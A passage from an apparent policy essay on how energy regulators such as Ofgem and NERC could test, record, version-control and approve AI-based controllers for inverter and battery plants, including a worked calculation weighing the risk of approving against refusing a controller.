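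Ofgem's *AI Technical Sandbox* (2026) proposed a 12-month pilot in which companies could test AI under supervision. In June, Ofgem (2026) reported broad support for the proposal and calls for more rigorous requirements where AI affects critical infrastructure or system-critical operations. In a separate call for input that month, Ofgem (2026) asked whether tools for testing, monitoring and auditing AI were mature enough and where the gaps were. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes good practice guidance.

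The terms of reference in the UK government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025) mention the prospect of autonomous grids. Yu's resulting independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy and a move to "risk-based operation and planning" with AI. That move would make the distinction between the four kinds of claim more important, since operators who rely on calculated risks need to know whether the calculations support a ranking or a probability.

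In North America, the closest binding rules are the standards for inverter-based resources, which apply to a plant whether or not its controller was trained on data. State authorities have also begun to examine utilities' use of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes a report that New York audited this use and cited risk in a "growing dependency".

### Instruments a regulator can use

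European rules already bring new power stations into service in stages. The grid operator first allows the owner to energise the site, then to run it for a limited period while tests continue, and finally to operate it permanently. In August 2026, Texas RE, the reliability body for the Texas region, outlined a draft NERC guideline for inverter plants that covers commissioning tests, subsequent monitoring and model validation, and periodic retests. For a shared policy, the regulator should apply the stages to the fleet as well as to each plant. It could approve ten plants, then have engineers inject small changes in voltage and measure the combined response before deciding on the next ten. These tests would reveal growing interaction at ordinary voltages, but not a change in behaviour at 1.15.

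In 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write standards that require owners of inverter plants to share disturbance recordings, and that provide for checks on how the plants performed after an event. For a learned controller, the recordings also need to include its inputs, its outputs and the version in use. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what inputs an AI system had received, what it did and why.

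Storage is no obstacle to recording. Twenty signals sampled 10,000 times a second, at four bytes per sample, take up 48 megabytes a minute. A questionnaire can't replace a recording. For its 2026 alert on computing loads, NERC (2026) planned to ask grid organisations 29 multiple-choice questions and one open question, but not to request data. The answers can show which precautions companies report taking, but not how their equipment behaved.

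**Predictions filed in advance.** Seismologists have a good model for this. Since 2007 the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability has collected forecasting models and scored them against later earthquakes. A grid regulator could likewise require a sealed copy of each cascade model, with its predictions for moderate disturbances. Suppose model X gives a 2% chance that several plants trip whenever the voltage reaches 1.07, and model Y gives 20%. Ten such disturbances without a trip would multiply the odds in favour of X by

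$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.80}\right)^{10} \approx 7.6$$

and a single disturbance with a trip would then multiply the odds in favour of Y by 10. Regulators would learn much faster this way than by waiting for blackouts, though mostly about moderate conditions.

For the battery plants, a second team could build its own study from the same data without seeing the first team's answer. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised similar exercises, in which several teams simulate the same experiment, sometimes before they see the results. A second study would expose typing errors and questionable choices, such as how to count runs that fail to finish, but not a mistake in the controller file that both teams received. The regulator should choose the second team and charge the applicant for it, because a consultant who depends on the applicant for future work has a reason to agree with its prediction.

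The regulator could approve one version of a controller, identified by its hash, so that retraining ends the approval. Ofgem's guidance recommends change control but does not go that far. A strict rule could be dangerous if it delayed the repair of a known fault, so owners would need permission to return immediately to an earlier approved version, and a quicker approval route for small changes. The FDA lets makers of some AI medical devices get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. A grid regulator could similarly renew approval automatically if the old and new versions respond in nearly the same way to extreme states in a software comparison.

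### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a controller that makes a cascade more likely, or block one that would have made it less likely. Let $q$ be the probability that the controller is harmful in an extreme state. If it is harmful, approving it adds $a$ blackouts a year, and if it is beneficial, approving it prevents $b$. If all blackouts are equally bad, approval reduces the expected number when

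$$q\,a < (1-q)\,b \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose the region expects 0.02 blackouts a year with the present controllers, 0.01 with controller A and 0.05 with controller B. Then $a$ is 0.03, $b$ is 0.01, and the regulator should approve if the chance of getting controller B is below 25%. With a 10% chance of B, approval gives an expected rate of

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.014$$

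which is lower than the present 0.02. A regulator who refused because of the 10% would leave the region at greater risk.

If a laboratory test reliably identifies controller B, and the regulator keeps the present controllers in that case, testing first lowers the rate further, to $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.011$. Each year of delay adds 0.006 expected blackouts compared with immediate approval, and the test then prevents 0.003 a year. A one-month test makes up for its delay within about two months of operation. A five-year test would need ten years, and the vendor would probably have retrained the controller by then.

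All of these rates are claims of the fourth and most demanding kind, so a regulator shouldn't treat 25% as a precise threshold. The calculation mainly shows that refusing approval also carries a risk, which is easy to overlook. After a blackout, people blame whoever approved the equipment. If a regulator had blocked a controller that would have prevented the blackout, few would notice, because the blackout may have many apparent causes and nobody can point to the missing controller. In its statement on the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E called for regulatory frameworks to adapt and described the panel's recommended solutions as already technologically deployable. Some means of reducing that kind of risk therefore existed, and delaying their use unnecessarily is also risky.

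If a simulation wrongly shows the batteries holding the voltage down, operators who trust it may retire shunt reactors or schedule fewer conventional plants for voltage control. The region would then depend on a battery response that nobody has observed at full scale. A regulator can limit this risk by approving the controller but barring operators from relying on it in extreme states until there is better evidence. Customers would then pay for some reserves that may turn out to be unnecessary.

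Ofgem warns companies about both overconfidence and lack of trust in AI, but weighing these two risks isn't a purely technical task. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that a scientific assessment can take account of social values if it includes the goals people want to achieve. For the battery plants, the regulator might set a goal of missing at most one harmful controller in a hundred, even if that means sending several harmless ones back for further tests. The regulator should publish this goal before it sees the simulation, so that neither the applicant nor the regulator's staff can adjust the standard to fit the result.
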